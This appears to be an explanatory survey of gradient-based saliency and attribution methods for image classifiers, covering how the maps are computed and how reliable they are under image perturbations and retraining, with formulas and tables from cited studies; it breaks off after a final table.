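# How reliable gradient-based saliency and attribution maps are across the regions of an image

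## How gradient and path attribution maps are computed

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one number for each class it has learned, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most classifiers are neural networks with a very large number of internal weights, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from them. An attribution map, or saliency map, partly makes up for this by scoring each pixel's influence on one chosen output. The map is an array of the same shape as the image, usually shown as a heatmap over the photograph. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed such maps for a network that grades eye disease from retinal images, with the idea that specialists could consult them on borderline cases.

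Gradient-based methods compute derivatives, which is usually faster than covering up parts of the image and recording how the output changes, as some other methods do. They differ mainly in where they take the derivatives and how they combine them.

### The gradient map

S(x) is the network's score for the chosen class, where x is the list of all pixel values. A final softmax step turns the scores of all classes into probabilities, but most methods start from the score before that step. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall.

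The gradient with respect to pixel i, ∂S/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score S changes when that pixel alone becomes slightly brighter. Backpropagation works through the network from output to input and computes this rate for every pixel in one pass. Simonyan and colleagues motivated using the gradient with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the gradient at that image gives the function's weights. The gradient map is the set of these derivatives arranged in the shape of the image.

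The same derivatives can produce quite different heatmaps, depending on how they are processed for display. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value, which discards the sign. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They reasoned that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". On handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign carries information. They also capped the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map black.

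Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. The rationale comes from linear models, where this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that where black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background always gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. The multiplication can also copy an edge from the photograph into the map when the gradient has no edge there.

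### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and there the score may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this with a function of a single input,

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though only the input could have moved the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. The output no longer responds to small changes in the input, so the gradient does not reflect the evidence that is present.

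Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients on the way to the image as well as at the image. It needs a baseline x′, a reference picture that stands for the absence of evidence, often an all-black one. IG follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along it and multiplies by the difference in pixel value:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

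No one can evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂S(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

With one step (m = 1) and a black baseline, this approximation is gradient times input, which gives 0 in the example. Five steps give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still gives that range as typical practice.

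Exact IG attributions sum over all pixels to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. As α runs from 0 to 1, the score at x′ + α(x − x′) changes at a rate equal to the sum over pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the local gradient. Integrating the whole sum gives S(x) − S(x′), and integrating each pixel's term gives that pixel's IG value. Completeness therefore provides a check on the number of steps, m. If the computed attributions sum to a value far from S(x) − S(x′), m is too small.

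According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness also gives meaning to an attribution's magnitude and sign. A pixel with a value of 0.1 accounts for 0.1 of the difference in output, and a negative value means that the pixel lowered the output. The gradient map has no comparable property. But completeness constrains only the total. Any other smooth path between the same two images gives the same sum but divides it differently among the pixels, so completeness doesn't show that a map credits the right ones.

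### SmoothGrad and the limits of averaging

Gradient maps of photographs look noisy, with bright specks scattered over regions that seem meaningless to people. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They changed an image in small steps into a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely relative to the largest derivative in the map.

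SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of K noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/K) × Σₖ M(x + gₖ), for k = 1, …, K,

where M is the map to be smoothed, the gradient map or any other, and each gₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time, noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and beyond 50 copies little changed. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, for want of an accepted measure.

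Sarpong and Commey show that as the number of noisy copies of an image x grows, the average of their signed gradients approaches the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at x is the original network's mean output over noisy versions of x. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed network. Even the signed average describes a somewhat different function from the one that classified the photograph.

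How much noise an average removes depends on how alike its terms are. Take K terms, each with variance s², and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances of size r s². Division by K² gives

variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/K).

This is a standard statistical result. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) contains a proof in almost this form, and *Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds that r can be the average correlation when correlations differ between pairs. With 50 independent terms, 2% of the variance remains. If r = 0.2, the remaining share is 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216, or about 22%, and increasing the number of terms to 500 only reduces it to 20.2%.

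The value of r for SmoothGrad depends on which source of variation is of interest (the 0.2 above is only illustrative). With the network and the image held fixed, the noise draws are independent, so r is 0 and averaging removes nearly all the scatter they cause. If the question is instead how much the map would change after retraining the network, r is probably above zero, because all 50 copies went through the same network and many of them are likely to share whatever is peculiar to that training run. Averaging more copies doesn't remove this shared part. Gradients at neighbouring steps of an IG path are probably correlated too, because they come from nearly identical images. Low variance also doesn't show that what remains is signal, since averaging preserves any error common to all the terms.

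### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at a late layer and averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps, which are grids that record where a learned pattern occurs. It then adds up the feature maps, using these averages as weights, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network used in the paper, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

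Guided backpropagation (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014, *Striving for Simplicity*) modifies the usual backward pass at every ReLU, the unit that computes max(0, z). It sets the signal to zero wherever the unit's forward input or the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. The resulting images are sharp, but they do not show a true gradient of the score.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

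People who call a map reliable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who call a map reliable may mean that it is stable. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, require that attributions change little when a small change to the image doesn't alter the decision. One can also check whether attributions stay similar when the same network is trained a second time.

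They may mean that the map marks what the network uses, which is usually called fidelity. This is the meaning most users care about and the hardest to check, because nobody has the true answer to compare with. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a bowl of ramen that a VGG-16 network correctly labelled "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlighted eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and the network could have relied on either set of regions.

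People may also call a map reliable if it differs between models that behave differently. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of a trained network with those of a network with random weights and those of a network trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained model.

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, shows how much these meanings can differ. It uses no network, so its output doesn't change with retraining and can't help tell two networks apart. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures resemble some popular saliency maps and can coincide with features that look relevant to the class. A very noisy map, by contrast, will differ between two models even if they behave identically, so a difference between maps is evidence that the models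 differ only when it exceeds the ordinary variation.

### Deletion, insertion and overlap

The deletion metric removes pixels in order of decreasing attribution and measures how quickly the class probability falls, so a smaller area under the probability curve is a better score. The insertion metric adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas and measures how quickly the probability rises, so a larger area is better. Overlap metrics compare the highlighted pixels with a hand-drawn object mask or box, for instance by measuring the share of attribution inside it.

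Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed deletion and insertion in this form as measures of fidelity that need no human judgement. Both depend on what replaces the missing pixels. A classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good network can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made the more basic objection that the score in this kind of test may drop only because the network was not trained on such altered images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins at the real image, and reports that insertion favours spread-out maps while deletion favours sharp ones. The two measures may therefore rank methods differently.

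Overlap with human-drawn boxes measures how well a map locates an object, not how faithfully it shows what the network used. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest patch above 15% of a Grad-CAM map's maximum and scored it against human-drawn boxes. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects modestly better than the gradient map, with an error of 56.5% against 61.1%. The network's wrong labels accounted for 30.4 points of each figure. But if a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, as Petsiuk and colleagues suggest it might, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower.

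### What counts as a region

A "region" of an image may be a set of adjoining pixels that a segmentation program has grouped by colour or texture, an object inside a human-drawn mask, the background outside that mask, or a cell of a regular grid. Grad-CAM computes its map on such a grid. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of its 14 by 14 grid covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and any finer detail in the heatmap comes from stretching the grid to the size of the photograph.

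Pixel-level methods need a rule for combining pixel scores into a score for a region. XRAI, a method built on IG, sums the attributions in each segment and, according to Sarpong and Commey, divides by the segment's area. With a complete method, the plain sum is the region's share of the difference in output, but positive and negative attributions can cancel. In the retina photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, the lesions had positive attributions at their rims and negative ones inside. These partly cancel when summed over a whole lesion, so the lesion looks less important than it would with a sum of absolute values.

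## How maps change when the image changes slightly

A good classifier usually gives the same answer for two photographs that nobody can tell apart, but their attribution maps can still differ a great deal. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) took a photograph of a dog and searched for the small change that would most alter a ResNet's gradient map, relative to the size of the change. The network labelled both versions "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two maps were remarkably different.

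Random noise can change the maps too, without any search for the worst case. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits, the class probability barely changed, but the maps varied considerably. Gradient-based maps were more stable than those from methods that cover up parts of the image, some of which changed dramatically.

### Why the gradient turns while the score stands still

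A gradient map consists of slopes, and a function's slope can change sharply while its value barely changes. For example, 0.001 × sin(1000x) always stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its derivative, cos(1000x), can go from 1 to −1 when x changes by only about 0.003.

With many pixels, the gradient can change direction as well as size, and then different pixels light up. Let g be the gradient at the image and H the table of second derivatives, which describes how each pixel's derivative responds to changes in every pixel. For a smooth network and a small change δ to the image,

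change in gradient ≈ Hδ,

change in score ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Suppose δ has length 0.01, is perpendicular to g, and points in a direction that H stretches by a factor of 100. The gradient then changes by a vector of length 1, which may be as long as the gradient itself, while the score changes by only ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. High curvature, meaning a large H at that image, therefore makes the map fragile even where it hardly affects the score.

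A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) falls entirely on the first pixel at (1.00, 0.99) and entirely on the second at (0.99, 1.00), although the output is 1 at both points.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) offered this geometry as an explanation for their results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They found near-copies of correctly classified images that looked the same to people and kept the same label but had very different maps. This happened with the gradient map, IG and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. In their examples, the highlighting moved to features that people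 would not consider relevant.

The ImageNet network was SqueezeNet, a small model of that period, and the changes were deliberately chosen. The result therefore shows that slight changes to an image can alter its map, but not how often camera noise would do so. It also shows that averaging gradients along a path doesn't prevent this. Completeness doesn't prevent it either, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions.

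Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out the link to curvature for the simplest possible network, f(x) = h(w·x), where w is a list of weights and h a smooth function of one number. The gradient is h′(w·x) times w. For an altered image y, the mean-value theorem and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|h″| × ‖w‖² × ‖y − x‖.

Their bound for IG also contains the curvature max|h″| multiplied by the distance between the image and the baseline, plus a term for the slope of h. However, the model is too simple to reproduce what Ghorbani and colleagues saw. It has one layer, so the gradient always points along w or directly against it, and the relative sizes of the pixels' derivatives never change. The highlighting can move to other pixels only if the model has several units whose slopes change separately.

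Gradient maps are more likely to shift with small changes to the image when the network is deep. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built networks with random weights, one input and one output, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points. With a single hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which the value at one point does not help predict the value at the next.

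Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L when L layers lie between the unit in question and the output. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active units. About half the units active for one input are also active for the other, so each layer halves the share of paths the two inputs have in common. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers. With the usual normalisation, it falls roughly as 1/√L, and they still found correlated gradients at 50 layers.

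This analysis explains why deep networks are prone to irregular gradients, but it supports few conclusions beyond that. It applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to lessen as training proceeds. Two nearly identical photographs also share far more active units than two typical inputs do.

### Three measures of stability

Researchers usually express stability as a number that grows as the map becomes less stable. Write Φ(x) for the map of image x, and let y range over all images within a small distance r of x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map:

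max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had divided the change in the map by the change in the image, which gives the local Lipschitz constant:

local Lipschitz constant = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replaced both changes by percentage changes and admitted only those y that keep the predicted class:

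relative input stability = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(y))/Φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − y)/x‖, ε).

The divisions by Φ(x) and x are pixel by pixel, and the small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Despite the metric's name, a high relative input stability means the map is unstable.

Max-sensitivity is never more than r times the local Lipschitz constant. But for the gradient map of a ReLU network, the Lipschitz ratio can become arbitrarily large even when max-sensitivity is small, because the gradient jumps by a fixed amount at a border no matter how short the step across it. Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do, and random sampling gives a reasonable estimate of it.

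Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant both depend on the scale of the attributions. For example, if the attributions of a two-pixel map change from (4, 2) to (3, 2) when the image moves by a distance of 0.1, the map has changed by 1 and the Lipschitz ratio is 10. Multiplying every attribution by 0.01 reduces the change to 0.01 and the ratio to 0.1, so the map seems a hundred times more stable, even though the heatmap looks the same after the usual rescaling for display. The percentage change is still 25% for the first pixel and 0% for the second, so relative input stability stays the same. A comparison of raw max-sensitivity between the gradient map and IG, for instance, may therefore reflect little more than their different ranges.

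Measuring change as a percentage can give faint pixels too much weight. A pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, while one that goes from 4 to 3 has changed by only 25%. In a photograph with a large, nearly blank background, those tiny values can dominate the score although no viewer would notice them. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measure on tables of credit, bail and income records, not images. Scaling each whole map to a standard overall magnitude before comparing also removes the units, without giving faint pixels this extra weight.

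Stability alone is worth little, whichever formula is used to measure it. A map that gives every pixel the same value for every image scores zero, the best possible score, on all three measures, but contains no information about the network. Yeh and colleagues made this point about their own measure. In their ImageNet experiments, the method with by far the best fidelity score was one they had designed to predict the effect of removing square patches. It was also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33, against 1.16 for gradient times input and 0.93 for IG. However, Sarpong and Commey point out that moderate smoothing can improve stability without harming fidelity, provided that fidelity means accuracy over a neighbourhood of the image rather than at the image itself.

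How stable a map should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that responds both to the object and to noise in the background, and the noise that matters differs from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier wants to see those background pixels even though they are unstable, while someone studying the objects would prefer a map that leaves them out. That second map would have to be more stable than the network.

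### Ordinary changes that leave the prediction intact

Tilted cameras and file compression alter images more often than worst-case perturbations do. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) introduced a benchmark with five such changes: a 15-degree rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, added Gaussian noise and strong JPEG compression. The study applied them to about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects, and computed maps with four methods on four networks.

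The benchmark counts a pair of images only if the network's top class is the same for both. If the prediction changes, the map should change too, so a test that included such pairs would partly measure the classifier's fragility. A pair still counts even if the probability of the top class drops steeply between the two images.

Three scores measure how similar the two maps are, with 1 meaning identical. Structural similarity compares patterns within small windows. Rank agreement compares the order of all the values. Top-100 overlap divides the number of values in the top 100 of both maps by the number in the top 100 of either. GradientSHAP is a method closely related to IG that uses random sampling, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on copies of the image with some regions hidden. The average scores on ImageNet were as follows.

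| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The middle columns make IG look more stable than it is, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled the rank correlation from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. IG's 0.60 is about 0.21 on the original scale, and Grad-CAM's 0.97 is about 0.93. An overlap of 0.06 means that the two IG maps share roughly 11 of their 100 highest values.

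Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute this to its coarse grid, here 7 by 7 cells, which absorbs small disturbances before they affect the ranking. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that much of Grad-CAM's stability comes from its low resolution.

Geometric changes disturbed the maps more than changes in brightness and noise did. Across the three gradient-based methods, the mean score was 0.497 for geometric changes and 0.557 for changes in brightness and noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that this mainly compares rotation with added noise. On average, the top class stayed the same in 30.9% of cases after rotation and 34.5% after added noise, but in only 0.1% after the shift and 0.8% after the brightness change.

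A more serious problem is that the scores compare the two maps position by position, and the published formulas include no step that rotates one map back. A map would score lower even if its highlighting followed the object exactly as the image rotated, so misalignment probably explains at least part of the gap between rotation and noise. The published retention rates are also hard to reconcile with one another. They average 63.3% for ImageNet, but even if the highest rates listed for the five changes all came from ImageNet, the average would be only about 41%. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

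### Changing the network instead of the map

If high curvature makes maps unstable, training a smoother network might help more than processing its gradients afterwards. Three studies from 2026 took this approach.

In March, Bhusal and colleagues trained a network on images altered to increase its error, a method called adversarial training. This made the gradient map sparser and less sensitive to added noise. But it worsened relative output stability, a measure from Agarwal and colleagues that divides the percentage change in the map by the change in the network's raw outputs. So Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs the network's early feature maps during training and use. They compared all three versions on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

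Blurring made the maps even more stable under noise, and removal tests showed no general loss of fidelity. But it only partly reversed the worsening in relative output stability caused by adversarial training. On Imagenette, the gradient map scored 2.74 on this measure for the normal network, 2.88 after adversarial training and 2.77 with blurring, where lower is better. In the main results, the networks with blurring never scored better than the normal ones on this measure. They were also much less accurate, at 66.6% on Imagenette against 96.3%.

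Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps from the three versions to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for the normal network, 2.99 after adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. When the maps were shown side by side, 58% of the students found those from the blurred network the easiest to understand. Some complained that the normal maps were too noisy and that the adversarial ones missed structure around the object. The blurred network also scored higher for trust, at 3.14 compared with 2.02 for the normal one, although it makes more mistakes. The students could not check what any of the networks used, so their ratings are evidence about how convincing the maps look.

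*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) describes a method that needs no extra training step. A larger learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, tends to lead training to flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions about the end of training, that such solutions also have lower curvature with respect to the pixels.

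Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the worst-case change in a map's direction, so the map's scale doesn't matter. For a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, the larger learning rate cut this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10. That corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees instead of 36, ignoring a small correction for changes in the output. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, sensitivity was already low and fell only from 0.11 to 0.07. An explicit penalty on the gradient gave similar results but took about four times as long to train. The researchers trained all these networks from scratch on small datasets and left large pretrained models to future work.

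A good stability score can be misleading. In one comparison, replacing the ReLU units of the trained ResNet-50 with smooth ones reduced sensitivity to 0.00, the best result in the study, but also reduced accuracy to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

In July 2026, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*) trained networks to use corresponding regions before and after a geometric change such as a mirror flip. Unlike the April benchmark, they compared the map of the flipped image with the flipped map of the original, so highlighting that moves with the object counts as stable. They divided each image into 16 regions, searched for a small set that was enough to support the prediction, and penalised the network if the search on the flipped image did not produce the mirrored regions in the same order. This training signal did not come from gradients.

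On ViT-B/16 and 100 ImageNet classes, stability under flips rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. The stability score measures how much the highlighted regions overlap, with a penalty for very large regions. Two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps during training scored 0.14 and 0.13 on the same test, no better than the original network. The insertion score also improved from 0.45 to 0.68, and the deletion score from 0.14 to 0.05. The stability scores appear to describe maps found by the same kind of region search that supplied the training signal, so they are weaker evidence about gradient maps.

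### Object and background pixels

None of the three training studies reports stability separately for the object and the background. Bhusal and colleagues and Mehrpanah and colleagues score whole maps. Jiao and colleagues come closest because they also measured localisation. Their training raised the share of attribution on the object from 0.55 to 0.68 for the region-search maps of ViT-B/16. For a gradient-based map of the same network, the share rose from 0.740 to 0.750, and the rate at which the highest point fell on the object dropped slightly, from 0.866 to 0.864. These figures measure where the attribution lies, so the attribution on the object could still change more or less under a flip than the attribution around it.

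The April benchmark has the same gap, and a whole-map average can easily hide differences in stability between the object and the background. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the picture. If its attributions are perfectly stable, scoring 1, and the background scores 0.6, the average is 0.64. If the background scores 1 and the object scores 0.6, the average is 0.96, even though the attributions changed on the object, where most people look. Scoring the pixels inside and outside an object mask separately would distinguish the two cases, and COCO already includes object outlines.

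## How maps change when the network is trained again

Training a network involves chance even when the data and settings stay the same, because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. Two runs can end with different weights but almost the same accuracy, and the map from one network doesn't show which regions the other's map would highlight.

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much the maps differ. They trained ResNet18, a small residual network, 30 times on Imagenette, and accuracy on held-out images ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image they computed 30 maps, and from these a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ at every pixel i. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the overall size of the mean map with the overall size of the variation:

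SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖ = √(Σᵢ μᵢ²) / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²).

The gradient map had an average SNR of 0.59, so the variation was about 1.7 times as large as the signal. The SNR also gives a rough estimate of the similarity between maps from two of these networks. If each map is μ plus an independent deviation, the product of two maps, summed over pixels, averages ‖μ‖², while the squared length of one map averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore about SNR²/(1 + SNR²).

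| Method (ResNet18, Imagenette) | SNR | Approximate cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

To save computing time, Woerl and colleagues used only 10% of the validation images for IG and 50 images for SmoothGrad, so the small difference between the two methods' results means little.

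Grad-CAM's lead is harder to interpret, because the usual version has no negative values. If each network produced a map of random numbers between 0 and 1, every pixel would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, giving an SNR of 1.73 even though the maps were unrelated. Structural similarity produced a similar ranking of the methods on four images, so Grad-CAM is probably the most repeatable, but by a smaller margin than the table shows. Its repeatability also depends on which feature of the maps is compared. According to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), Grad-CAM maps from separately trained networks have high structural similarity because they consist of compact blocks, but their highest-scoring pixels overlap only modestly.

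The ratio may exaggerate the visible differences between gradient maps. Two networks that respond to the same edge with opposite signs count as disagreeing, although heatmaps of their absolute values would look alike. But for a photograph of a golf ball, two of the networks highlighted visibly different areas, with almost no overlap. Woerl and colleagues picked that pair by hand to show how large the differences can get, so it isn't typical.

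### What makes the maps more or less repeatable

To test how a network's design affects its maps, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks of each design on pictures of clothing. Widening the layers by adding filters raised the SNR roughly in proportion to the square root of the width. Adding layers, ReLU units or max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small window) lowered it. The simplest linear networks gave the most repeatable maps. Their training problem has no separate local optima, so different runs reach nearly the same solution.

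The effect of depth fits Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that gradients become more irregular as layers are added, but it doesn't hold for every kind of map. On Imagenette, the much deeper ResNet101 had a lower SNR (0.44) than ResNet18 for the gradient map but a higher SNR (3.17) for top-layer Grad-CAM.

Giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the SNR of the gradient map only from 0.69 to 0.83 in this experiment. Assuming the signal stayed equally strong, about 70% of the variance remained, due to other random choices during training, such as the order of the images. Highlighted features still moved from one network to another.

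*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports a far more extreme case in molecular data on corals. When only the random seed changed, the features chosen by gradient size overlapped no more than expected by chance, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. When the starting weights were the same but the training samples differed, the index was 0.13 to 0.30. With so few samples, the starting weights influenced the selection more than the data did.

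### Averaging over independently trained networks

Averaging the maps of K separately trained networks divides the variance at each pixel by K, because the training runs are independent and the correlation r in the earlier formula for the variance of a mean is therefore 0. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √K while the expected map stays the same, so the SNR rises by the same factor. With 30 networks, the factor is √30 ≈ 5.5, and the gradient map's SNR rises from 0.59 to about 3.2.

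The ratio of 0.59 is slightly too high because the mean of 30 maps still contains some noise, which is included as signal. A method whose maps had no common signal would still score about 1/√30 ≈ 0.18. Correcting for this noise lowers the ratio to about 0.56.

SmoothGrad can't replace averaging maps over separately trained networks, because it passes all its noisy copies of the image through one network. However, averaging over networks requires training 30 of them.

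Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that for the gradient map and IG, the average of several networks' maps is the map of their average output, since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The averaged map therefore describes an ensemble, a classifier that averages the networks' scores. The result doesn't cover maps of absolute values, or Grad-CAM, which multiplies gradients by feature maps that differ between networks.

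### Where in the image the maps vary

A single ratio per image can't show which regions are repeatable. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean attribution is 1 in the 10 pixels covered by the object and 0 in the background. The SNR is √10/√25 ≈ 0.63, close to the figure for the gradient map, even though the mean of each object pixel is twice its standard deviation and the background is pure noise. The SNR would be the same if every pixel in the image had a mean 0.63 times its standard deviation.

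The per-pixel means and standard deviations contain the missing information. Dividing one by the other gives a reliability map:

Rᵢ = |μᵢ| / σᵢ.

If the attributions at a pixel follow a normal distribution, about 98% of training runs give that pixel the same sign when Rᵢ = 2, but only 69% do when Rᵢ = 0.5. With 30 networks, the mean at a pixel with Rᵢ = 0.5 is still about 2.7 standard errors from zero. The average network therefore almost certainly responds to that pixel, but a single network's map does not reliably show how.

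In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) drew maps of this kind for small photographs and faces, using the inverse ratio σᵢ/μᵢ. On a face showing surprise, guided backpropagation varied less than integrated gradients around the relevant features. They judged this by eye, and a map that varies little isn't necessarily faithful.

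Their deletion tests show why the division by σᵢ matters. For ensembles and IG on CIFAR-10, deleting the pixels with the highest standard deviation σᵢ first gave a better deletion score in nine of the ten classes than deleting those with the highest mean first. So the pixels whose attributions vary most between networks are often important to the prediction. A map of σᵢ alone would mark many of them as unreliable simply because their attributions are large.

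*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that people usually read the variance of attributions across retrained networks as uncertainty in the explanation, but that under certain conditions it shows which pixels make the prediction itself uncertain. With a complete method such as integrated gradients (IG), the pixels' attributions add up to the difference in output between the image and a baseline, so the variance of that difference is the sum of all the pixels' variances and covariances. It equals the sum of the variances alone only if the covariances sum to zero.

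Few studies report the variation separately for objects, backgrounds and edges, and Bykov and colleagues come closest to doing so. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so only the digit carried useful information. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. At each pixel, they took the 5th percentile, the average and the 95th percentile of the 100 attributions.

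| Map built from 100 networks | Share of positive attribution on the digit |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 99.99% |
| Average | 93.6% |
| 95th percentile | 77.4% |

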